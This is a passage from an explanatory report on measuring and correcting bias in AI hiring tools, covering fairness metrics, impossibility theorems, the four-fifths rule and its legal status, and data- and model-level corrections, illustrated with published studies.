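P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

The perfect selector passes with 100% for both groups. Taking 35 from each group fails, because a qualified person then has a 70% chance in A and a 100% chance in B. Computer scientists call this measure equal opportunity. A stricter version, error rate balance, also requires the tool to let through the same share of unqualified people from each group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that error rates may matter more to applicants, particularly when their own choices affect the outcome, as when someone is deciding whether to train for a job. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) also suggests that decision-makers may care more about equal predictive value:

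P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

An employer wants a recommendation to mean the same thing whoever the applicant is. With 35 people from each group, everyone selected from A is qualified but only 20 of the 35 from B are, or 57%. Calibration asks for the same consistency at every score s:

P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B)

Psychologists who design tests have long used calibration as their standard, and they call a test that meets it free of predictive bias. A calibrated tool can still have a different predictive value for each group. Suppose the applicants it selects all score either 0.9 or 0.6, and that in both groups 90% of those who score 0.9 and 60% of those who score 0.6 are qualified. If it selects 40 applicants with the higher score and 10 with the lower from one group, and 10 with the higher and 40 with the lower from the other, then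 84% of those selected from the first group are qualified, compared with 66% from the second.

The last measure compares an application with a copy of itself. If x is everything in the application except the signs of identity, a tool is invariant to a change of name when

f(x, Emily) = f(x, Lakisha)

for every x. Correspondence experiments test for this, usually on average over many applications. The measure expresses the idea behind the ban on disparate treatment, and it suits people who think the law should concern itself with how employers treat individuals. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), lawyers at the US Justice Department write that the main federal statute on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, guarantees "equal treatment, not equal outcomes".

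Invariance is easy to test because it needs no data on who is qualified. But a tool whose scores don't change with the applicant's name can still mark down graduates of women's colleges. Invariance can also conflict with calibration. In the earlier example of unrecorded experience with large computer systems, the model's predictions were correct on average for each sex only because it scored matched men and women differently.

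### Why no tool can pass every test

The best-known proofs that two measures of fairness can conflict came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, and with rates that different, a program whose ratings are equally accurate for both groups must make errors at different rates.

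Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no selection:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In hiring, the terms mean the following:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, so 1−FNR is the true-positive rate.
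- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose group A has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, and group B has 20 qualified and 80 unqualified. In each group, a tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants (FNR = 0.2), and 80% of those it selects are qualified (PPV = 0.8). In A, it selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, so its false-positive rate is 10/50, or 0.20. In B, it selects 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people, so the rate is 4/80, or 0.05. The rates differ only because A has a larger share of qualified applicants.

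A developer who wants equal false-positive rates has to give up something else. She could select 16 unqualified applicants from B, but only half of those selected from B would be qualified. Or she could lower A's false-positive rate to 0.05 and keep the predictive value at 0.8, but the tool would select only 10 of A's 50 qualified applicants.

The table gives results for several selection methods, with the figure for A first in each pair. The last row is a lottery that gives every applicant a 40% chance.

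| Method | People selected | Impact ratio | True-positive rate | Predictive value | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 50, 20 | 0.40 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 35 from each group | 35, 35 | 1.00 | 70%, 100% | 100%, 57% | 0%, 19% |
| Equal predictive value and true-positive rates | 50, 20 | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Equal error rates | 50, 32 | 0.64 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% |
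| Lottery | 40, 40 | 1.00 | 40%, 40% | 50%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

A lottery has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, and it ignores names, but it is useless for finding good workers. An employer therefore has to report accuracy alongside any of these measures.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people.

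A little algebra shows why the conditions conflict. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, p. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x, then py + (1−p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1−p) × (1−y)

Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated in both groups, and qualified people score 0.7 on average in each. Unqualified people then average 0.3 in group A, where half the people are qualified, but 0.075 in group B, where a fifth are. Those two averages can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly, scoring every qualified person 1 and every unqualified person 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal averages for qualified people and equal averages for unqualified people) only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are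 nearly perfect.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a badly designed tool can still fail them. For yes-or-no decisions, a tool that never selects an unqualified person can also meet them when base rates differ, because its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 whatever the base rate. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. The perfect selector meets them, but it selects groups at different rates when their base rates differ.

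These theorems concern the pattern of decisions, so they apply equally to human decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Neither a vendor nor a human recruiter can honestly promise decisions that are unbiased in every sense. Mullainathan, one of the three, also argues that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, which is compatible with this result.

### Choosing a measure and defending it

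One can accept the proofs and still argue that an employer doesn't need to satisfy every measure. It can pick one, explain why it suits the job, and report the results for the others. Kleinberg and colleagues leave room for this because they don't recommend which measure to give up. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the harm a tool does depends on how people use it.

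The reply is stronger in hiring than in criminal justice. A false positive can put a defendant in jail, but it gets a job applicant an interview she wasn't qualified for. Applicants are hurt by false negatives. In the third row of the table, qualified people have the same chance of being recommended in both groups, and recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified. Unqualified people are still recommended at different rates. Most people would find that easier to accept than unequal rates of wrongful detention, though applicants from B could fairly object that A gets most of the undeserved interviews. A developer might also need a different cut-off for each group to get this result, which raises the problem of disparate treatment.

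Employers have an interest in which measure of bias they choose. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, cite a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor searches the possible data or models for ones that give flattering figures. An employer is more believable if it names its measure before seeing the results and explains the choice. Raghavan and colleagues found that precise definitions had sometimes backfired by lending credibility to vague claims about "de-biasing".

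The premise holds only in a narrower form than vendors' advertising suggests. "Unbiased" has several precise definitions, and a claim to have removed bias means little unless it specifies one.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in the 1970s. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972, but find no official explanation for the 80% figure. According to an account from a meeting of the people who wrote the guidance, 80% was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. The writers would have preferred a statistical test, but the staff enforcing the guidance could not have carried one out.

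The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies made the rule federal policy in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines include several exceptions (EEOC, 1978). A gap within the rule's limit may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The agencies will not usually examine the separate stages of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall, so they can miss a screening tool with a poor ratio if later interviews make up the difference. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

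The agencies explained at the time that the rule was meant to direct their attention to serious discrepancies, not to serve as a legal definition. The EEOC then faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. A low ratio does not decide a case. The employer can answer that its test is valid, meaning that it predicts or measures something the job requires, and that the business needs it. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would have served the employer about as well with less effect on the group. Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and that one federal court held that satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence.

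Software developers have treated the rule with less caution. Watkins and Chen describe how computer scientists turned it into a formula called "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness toolkits, without the comparison population, the proof of cause or the business defence that a court would consider. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues looked at the websites of 18 companies that sold hiring assessments and found that three mentioned the rule.

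The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional, because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, unequal results matter only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that disparate-impact law judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, a standard that suits software as well as it suits a paper test.

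According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned as of July to rescind its interpretive guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Rescinding them would not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. Employers would lose the standard method of showing that a challenged test is valid, but anyone could still calculate the impact ratio, which is only arithmetic.

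### Who counts as qualified

Checking for equal true-positive rates or equal predictive value requires knowing who is qualified. In practice, the developer uses a label, such as a manager's rating, and counts people as qualified if their label is favourable.

Suppose that 50 people in B are really as good as the 50 in A, but that prejudiced managers would rate only 20 of them highly. The "perfect" selector then matches the ratings and passes both tests, but it rejects 30 good applicants from B. Its true-positive rate for B is 40%, rather than the 100% measured against the ratings. Selecting the 50 good applicants from each group would be the accurate policy, though it would seem to favor B to anyone who trusts the ratings. The impossibility result would also no longer apply, because the true base rates are equal.

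Much of the disagreement over measures is about whether the label is accurate. People who trust it think equal selection rates sacrifice merit, while people who think it understates one group's ability see equal rates as a rough correction. Some evidence supports the doubters. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that employment tests predict performance to some degree but often disadvantage minority candidates, even though they perform about as well on the job as white candidates. That doesn't establish that base rates are equal for any particular job, and an employer who assumes so without checking could be wrong in either direction.

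Even a fair label usually exists only for the people a firm hired. An employer can calculate the predictive value by tracking what share of its hires did well. The true-positive rate, which matters most to qualified applicants, is the hardest to calculate because the employer also needs to know how many good people it turned away.

### Small numbers

Comparing selection rates doesn't require labels, but it does require enough applicants. If a tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from group A, and only 10 people apply from group B, each person passed from B raises the impact ratio by 0.2. An even-handed tool that gives everyone in B a 50% chance will still pass three or fewer of them 17% of the time, for a ratio of 0.6 or lower. A biased tool that gives them only a 30% chance will pass four or more 35% of the time and satisfy the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines let an employer with few applicants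 use evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere, but this helps only if the tool and the applicants stay much the same.

With large samples the rule has the opposite fault, because gaps that are certainly real can still pass. The experiment on 108 large companies found a callback ratio of 0.92, which comfortably satisfies the rule, although there was no serious doubt that discrimination had occurred.

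The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, but it rejects members of the second group five times as often.

### Combinations of groups

A tool can also pass the four-fifths test for race and for sex but fail it for a combination of the two. If 100 people from each of four groups apply, the tool might select 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is then 50% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, and also 50% for men and 40% for women. Both ratios are 0.8, which passes. But the selection rate for Black women is 30%, only 0.6 times the rate for each of the other three groups.

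Gaps between groups can cancel out completely when selection rates are compared by race and by sex separately. If a tool selects 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women from equal numbers of applicants in each group, the ratios for race and for sex are both exactly 1. Yet Black women are selected at only two thirds of the rate for Black men.

The Guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnicity but do not list combinations, so an employer could follow them and miss both cases. New York City's bias audits do report combinations of race and sex. The other measures have the same problem. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), warns that equal error rates overall do not guarantee equal error rates within smaller categories, such as defendants with similar criminal records, and that someone has to decide how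 narrow the categories should be.

Finer categories have fewer people, so their selection rates are noisier. The Guidelines' five racial and ethnic groups make ten when divided by sex. Dividing those by age (over or under 40) and by disability makes 40, and 400 applicants would then average ten to a group. Comparing every group with the most successful one makes the noise worse, since the top group's lead is probably due in part to luck. If ten groups have 50 applicants each and a tool gives everyone the same 30% chance of selection, the highest and lowest selection rates will typically be about 20 percentage points apart, and at least one impact ratio will almost always be below 0.8. An auditor who checks every combination needs many more applicants, or a significance test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

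## Curating the data and hiding group membership

After choosing a measure of bias, an employer still has to improve its tool's performance on it. The third premise of the argument for correction is that developers can do this legally and without unacceptable drawbacks. Many start with the training data. They can alter the records of past decisions, hide whatever reveals an applicant's group, or collect information the firm never had.

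### Rebalancing, relabelling and reweighing

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied. Its recruiters advanced 200 of the men (20%) and 100 of the women (10%). A model trained on those decisions will tend to reproduce the gap.

Rebalancing evens out the number of records from each group, but in this case the numbers are already even. If a firm had records for 900 men and 100 women, a developer could enter each woman's record nine times, but the rate at which recruiters advanced women would stay the same. Errors about women would count for more in training, though the copies would add no new information about them.

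Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, go further and break the link between group and label. One of their methods is relabelling, which they call massaging. The developer changes some of the recorded decisions, and a formula gives the number of pairs to switch:

M = gap × (women × men) / everyone = 0.10 × (1,000 × 1,000) / 2,000 = 50

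She marks 50 rejected women as advanced and 50 advanced men as rejected, which leaves 150 advanced people in each group. To choose them, she trains a model on the original records, then takes the rejected women with the highest scores and the advanced men with the lowest. These were the most borderline cases, so switching them should disturb other patterns in the data the least.

Reweighing leaves every decision as it was and makes some records count for more than others. If G is the person's group and Y is the decision, each record gets the weight

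P(G) × P(Y) / P(G, Y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and decision were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that do. Half the applicants are women and recruiters advanced 15% of all applicants, so 7.5% of the records would be expected to be for women whom recruiters advanced. Only 5% are, so each of those records gets a weight of 7.5 / 5 = 1.5.

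| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, advanced | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Women, rejected | 900 | 0.944 | 850 |
| Men, advanced | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Men, rejected | 800 | 1.0625 | 850 |

Both groups now have a rate of 15%. If a training procedure can't use weights, the developer can repeat some records and drop others until the counts match the last column.

Resampling the training data can reduce bias with little loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders used US census records of 48,842 people to train models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. One model's rate of predicting high earnings was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they duplicated some records and removed others, starting with borderline cases, the gap fell to 3.3 points and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. They measured accuracy against the original labels,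 because any other choice would have required guessing which labels were wrong. If a firm's labels are prejudiced, some of the measured loss in accuracy comes from the model no longer reproducing that prejudice.

All these methods except simple rebalancing assume that recruiters would have advanced both groups at the same rate if nobody had discriminated. Nobody can check that from the records. If half of the ten-point gap came from a real difference in relevant experience, the corrected data exaggerate women's prospects compared with men's. If the women were the stronger applicants, advancing 15% of each group is still unfair to them. Kamiran and Calders prove that when the labels are correct, a perfect model loses accuracy in proportion to the gap it closes. In this example it would lose five points, since 100 of its 2,000 decisions would have to be wrong.

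Reweighing also corrects a group's average without regard to which of its members were treated badly. Suppose recruiters were prejudiced only against the 500 women whose résumés mentioned a women's college or club, and advanced 10 of them, compared with 90 of the other 500 women. After reweighing, the advancement rate in the data is about 3% for women with such a mention, 26% for the other women, and 15% for men. A model trained on these data would still penalize the mention, and it would favor the other women over men. An employer who looked only at the overall rates for men and women would think the problem had been solved.

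### Why deleting names leaves proxies

Many employers would rather hide an applicant's group from the model than alter the records. The obvious way is to delete the column that states it, which can narrow the gap between groups but doesn't do so reliably. In the census data, Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the column for sex left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.7 points instead of 16.5. Another column still revealed the sex of married people by recording whether they were husbands or wives. Deletion worked better on Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation and the gap fell from 34.9 points to 17.9.

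A developer can also delete the proxies, but they often carry information about the job. When Kamiran and Calders removed the columns most closely correlated with sex, one after another, accuracy fell along with the gap between the sexes. Almost every combination they tried of a model type with reweighing, relabelling or resampling struck a better balance between accuracy and reducing the gap.

Tools that read whole documents have no column for sex that could be deleted. They often turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model can compute with. The list can reveal a person's sex even though no single number in it stands for sex.

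Researchers first tried to remove gender from embeddings of single words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in embeddings computed from Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Much of the stereotyping lay along one direction, roughly the difference between "she" and "he". They removed that component from the embeddings of words such as "nurse", which have no gender by definition, and kept it for words such as "queen". Their tests showed much less bias and little loss of usefulness.

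Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this mostly hid the bias. They could still recover gender from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. The original tests used the same definition of bias as the method itself, so a good result was less informative than it looked.

### A test with a known bias

It is hard to tell whether a correction has worked on real hiring data, because nobody knows what unbiased decisions would have looked like. Isley and colleagues got around this by adding a bias of known size to data and trying to remove it. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's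 by an average of b points each, and trained models on the altered scores. They tried values of b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest average gap they added between men and women was five points. Most applicants score between 10 and 17.

Each model picked the top 20% of applicants. Isley and colleagues counted the women among them and looked up everyone's original scores. They also ran a correspondence experiment, in which a language model produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", and fraternity and sorority memberships.

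As the earlier discussion of label bias explained, a model inherits more of the bias in its labels when its features reveal more about an applicant's sex. In this experiment the relation is

bias of the model = bias when trained on the true scores + 2b × r

where r is the average rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the male version of an application replaces the female one. For ordinary embeddings r was 0.91. A model trained with b at 2.5 should therefore take over about 4.6 of the five points. The measured bias broadly followed this prediction. The share of women in the selected group dropped to practically zero, and its average original score fell too, because the model was replacing stronger women with weaker men. With a different company's embeddings r was 0.67, so the model inherited less.

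Isley and colleagues also measured how well a model could guess an applicant's gender from each kind of data. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher probability of being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. With ordinary embeddings, the model scored 99.6%, although the developers had left out the applicants' stated gender.

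They first tried redaction, replacing names with a placeholder and words such as "he" and "she" with "they" before computing the embeddings. A redacted tool is certain to pass the correspondence experiment, because the male and female versions of an application become the same text. But the AUC fell only to 81.3%. Men and women evidently still differed in what they wrote about, or in what their referees wrote about them, and a model can base the penalty on those differences. An audit that only swaps names would miss this remaining bias. The groups selected after redaction had fewer women and lower original scores than those selected with the best method.

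Another approach adjusts the embeddings so that none of their numbers correlates with gender, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for words. If it worked perfectly, men and women would be selected at equal rates, whatever their qualifications. Like reweighing, it assumes that this is the right outcome, which hurts a group that is better qualified on average. Women in this pool seem to have been somewhat better qualified. The people this method selected had lower original scores than those the best method selected, and a moderate bias between matched applications remained.

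They also tried averaging. The model scores the male and female versions of each application, and the applicant gets a weighted average of the two:

w × f(male version) + (1 − w) × f(female version)

Both versions of any application then get the same result, so averaging also passes the correspondence experiment. It generally did better than redaction or the adjusted embeddings, but compared with the best method, it selected far fewer women and a much less academically prepared group.

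The reason goes back to features missing from the data. Even when Isley and colleagues trained the ordinary model on the true scores, it rated male versions about 0.6 points below female ones, with a wide margin of error. The officers did not seem to be biased against men. Once Isley and colleagues accounted for relevant qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. More likely, the embeddings had missed part of the academic record, on which women did better, and the model used gender to fill the gap. Averaging removed that substitute without supplying the missing information, so women's scores came out too low.

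### Listing what should count

Isley and colleagues argue for giving a model only the information that ought to matter, rather than starting with the whole application and removing gender, as redaction, adjusted embeddings and averaging do. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items, and had a language model read each application and fill in the values. Transcripts supplied 335 items, such as grades in calculus or microeconomics. Letters of recommendation supplied 39, essays 14 and résumés eight. A simpler model then learned how much weight to give each item.

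The rubric began with the officers' own scoring guide. Isley and colleagues watched the officers work and sat in on committee discussions. When an early model's score was far from an officer's, they looked for information they had missed. They also checked whether the language model filled in the rubric differently for male and female versions of the same documents. Most differences were close to zero, though a few items shifted detectably.

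A model could guess gender from the completed rubrics with an AUC of only 61.7%. The bias between matched applications was practically zero however much bias the labels contained. At every level of added bias, the group selected using the rubric also had the best balance of men and women and the highest original scores. The rubric did well on grade averages and standardized test scores, but was not always the best.

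Isley and colleagues then gave a model both the rubric and the ordinary embeddings. It predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model given only the rubric, but the true scores less accurately. The officers had based their scores almost entirely on criteria in the rubric, so the embeddings mainly helped the model predict the added bias. A developer with real data has only the biased scores to test against, and would have picked the model that was worse at predicting the true scores.

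These results are the best evidence in this area that correcting the data can remove label bias and select better people at the same time. However, the test favoured the rubric, because the "true" scores came from officers who followed the guide on which the rubric was based. Isley and colleagues partly address this by also looking at students who enrolled in 2024 and their first-year grades in core quantitative courses. When they biased those grades in men's favour, the rubric still selected students with better real grades than ordinary embeddings did. This check covers only people the program had admitted. They got similar results when they added a bias in favour of white applicants, but they had no matched applications to test for racial bias directly.

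The added bias was also easy for a rubric to block, because it depended only on whether the applicant was a man or a woman, and a rubric that barely reveals gender leaves a model little way to learn it. Real evaluators may instead undervalue things that women do more often. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which belongs in the rubric but would get too little weight if past evaluators had looked down on it. They tested this kind of bias by skewing the labels in favor of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still treated matched applications alike and selected more women than the model using ordinary embeddings. But the quality of its selections fell as the skew grew, and eventually dropped below that of the ordinary model, because the majors were legitimate items in the rubric and the model had learned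 the distorted weights on them directly.

Isley and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one master's program and that the results still need to be confirmed in hiring. They expect the method to work wherever experts can say clearly what they are looking for. Employers may find that harder than admissions officers do, and they usually have less information about applicants. More than four fifths of the items came from transcripts, which many employers never see, and only eight came from the résumé. When Isley and colleagues kept a random tenth of the rubric model's features, bias stayed near zero but the selected group was weaker. An employer with a short rubric might therefore get a tool that treats men and women alike but isn't very good at finding the best candidates of either sex. A good rubric also takes a lot of time from people who know the job, which adds to the cost.

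### Gathering better labels

A firm cannot learn how rejected applicants would have done by reworking old records. It has to give some of them a chance. Li and colleagues, who built the résumé screener that raises candidates' scores for upside potential, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

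Li and colleagues trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each of them choose whom to interview from those that arrived later. Both predicted whether an applicant would get and accept an offer if interviewed, and both learned only from people the firm had interviewed. This avoids treating a recruiter's rejection as proof that someone was unsuitable. The ordinary model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus:

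score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of features and x̄ is the average list. V measures how much the features vary across the training records and grows as records accumulate. B is therefore large for an applicant whose features are rare in those records and shrinks as the firm interviews more people like her. With the factor of 1.96, the score is roughly the top of the range in which her true chance probably lies.

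Suppose an economics graduate and a theater graduate both have a predicted chance of 10%. The exploring model gives the economics graduate a bonus of only two points, because the firm has interviewed hundreds of economists, and the theater graduate a bonus of twelve, because it has interviewed only five theater graduates. The model therefore picks the theater graduate, at 22% against 12%. Her result then goes into the training data. If theater graduates do badly, their predicted chance falls along with their bonus, and the model stops choosing them.

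The table shows whom each method would have interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants.

| Method | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
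| Ordinary model with a quota | 19% | About 10% |

The ordinary model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Using a better label did not prevent this drop. The exploring model more than doubled the share and kept most of the ordinary model's advantage over the recruiters in finding people the firm would hire. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters (41% for the ordinary model and 38% for the exploring model, compared with 34%).

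Hiding group membership made the exploring model less effective at widening the pool. Without data on race, ethnicity and gender, it selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, though still more than the recruiters did. The Asian share of its selections rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were the largest group, so being Asian had lowered their bonuses. With that shared trait hidden, their less common jobs and degrees made them look unusual.

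The quota required the ordinary model's choices to reflect the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, so it had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none. The exploring model chose more such applicants overall but varied the number from batch to batch. How much this firm had to give up to widen access therefore depended heavily on the method.

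All the hiring rates for the models are estimates, since Li and colleagues worked from old records and nobody ran either model live. They estimated how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants it did interview. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses in the rejected applicants that the data did not record. Li and colleagues could test for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. Cowgill found similar evidence at a quite different firm, where recruiters' opinions added nothing to a model's predictions.

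Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months covered. The exploring model could add a result to its training data only when the firm's recruiters had happened to interview the same person. The researchers therefore simulated Black applicants becoming steadily more likely to succeed. The exploring model learned this quickly, but the ordinary one learned it slowly because it had been selecting so few Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected, which a quota would not have done.

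Exploration costs money because the firm pays for every interview, and some of the bonuses go to people who turn out to be unsuitable. It also can't correct a biased label. If interviewers mark women down, interviewing more women will only make the model more confident in its wrong estimates. Li and colleagues counted someone as a good choice if the firm's own managers hired them, and they had performance ratings for only a few hundred of the people hired.

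## Adjusting the model or its scores, and what the law allows

A developer who can't get better data can still correct a tool by changing how the model is trained or by adjusting its scores. In theory, holding applicants to different standards by race or sex loses the least accuracy, but American employers may not legally do this. Vendors have turned to indirect methods instead, with mixed results.

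### Constraints and adversaries

Ordinary training looks for the formula with the smallest average error. Training under a fairness constraint looks for the most accurate formula among those that keep the gap between groups within a limit. If SR is a group's selection rate and the limit is five percentage points, the developer asks for

smallest error, subject to |SR(A) − SR(B)| ≤ 0.05

Many programs do this by adding the gap to the quantity they minimize:

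error + λ × gap

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As the developer raises λ, training puts less weight on features that widen the gap and add little to the predictions. She tries several values of λ, measures the error and the gap for each on records left out of training, and picks the compromise she prefers.

The developer needs to know the group of everyone in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need to know an applicant's group. Suppose the model has to pass men and women at equal rates, and the women in the data have less experience on average. Because the model can't add points for being a woman, it may add them for a degree that mostly women take. This helps men who have the degree but not women who lack it.

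Adversarial training uses two models. One scores applicants, and the other, called the adversary, tries to guess each applicant's group from the score or from the first model's internal numbers. The developer trains them in turn. She adjusts the adversary to guess better, then adjusts the first model to reduce

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The first model does best on this measure when it predicts the label well and the adversary guesses group membership badly. Training ends when the adversary does little better than chance. The two groups end up with similar scores overall if the adversary is given only the score, and with similar error rates if it is also given the true label. Raghavan and colleagues describe a related approach, in which an encoder removes information about group membership from the data before anyone trains a hiring model on it.

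Even if one adversary fails to recover the information, a stronger model might succeed. Gonen and Goldberg similarly recovered gender from supposedly neutral word embeddings. Free toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn include adversarial training, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that users still have to put together an audit themselves.

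Fairness constraints and adversarial training reduce accuracy when the groups actually differ in the quality the employer wants, because the model has to ignore some of what it could have learned. When the gap between groups comes from a biased label or from chance patterns in a small sample, these methods may not make the model any worse at predicting that quality, although its accuracy measured against the biased label will still fall.

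### Separate cut-offs and re-ranked lists

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a simpler correction in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The developer leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off score.

In the earlier example, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. A single cut-off of 60 points might pass 40 of the qualified people in A (80%) but only 12 in B (60%). Lowering B's cut-off to 55 might pass 16 of its qualified people, also 80%. If this also passes six more unqualified people from B, four more decisions are right but six more are wrong, so the total number of correct decisions falls by two out of 200. To equalize false-positive rates as well, the developer may have to accept or reject some applicants at random.

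When a given score means the same thing in both groups, a single cut-off is the most accurate, and separate cut-offs reduce accuracy. But if the model underrates people in group B, a lower cut-off for them can make the selection more accurate. To use separate cut-offs, the employer needs to know every applicant's group when it decides, and it needs a sample of people whose quality it already knows to set the cut-offs.

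Re-ranking adjusts the order of a list by group, much as separate cut-offs adjust yes-or-no decisions. A simple method fills the list one place at a time and keeps each group close to a target share. Suppose 40% of the people who match a recruiter's search are women, so the target for women is 40%, and the model's order by score is man 95, man 94, man 92, woman 91, man 90, man 88, woman 87. The program takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless that would leave a group below its share of the places filled so far, rounded down to a whole person. The first three places must include one woman (40% of three is 1.2), so the woman with 91 moves up from fourth to third. The first five must include two, so the woman with 87 moves up from seventh to fifth. The top five now contains three men and two women, instead of four men and one woman.

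LinkedIn added re-ranking to the search tool it sells to recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports that in a live test the number of searches with representative results almost tripled, with no statistically significant change in the company's business measures. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all users of the tool. This is good evidence that a company can make a correction with little harm to its business. It doesn't establish that more women got jobs, since recruiters still chose whom to contact and hire.

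| Method | When it uses group membership | What else it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | In training | Labels | May reward proxies |
| Adversary | In training | Labels | Hard to confirm that it worked |
| Separate cut-offs | For each applicant | Labels for a sample, to equalize true-positive rates | Openly different standards |
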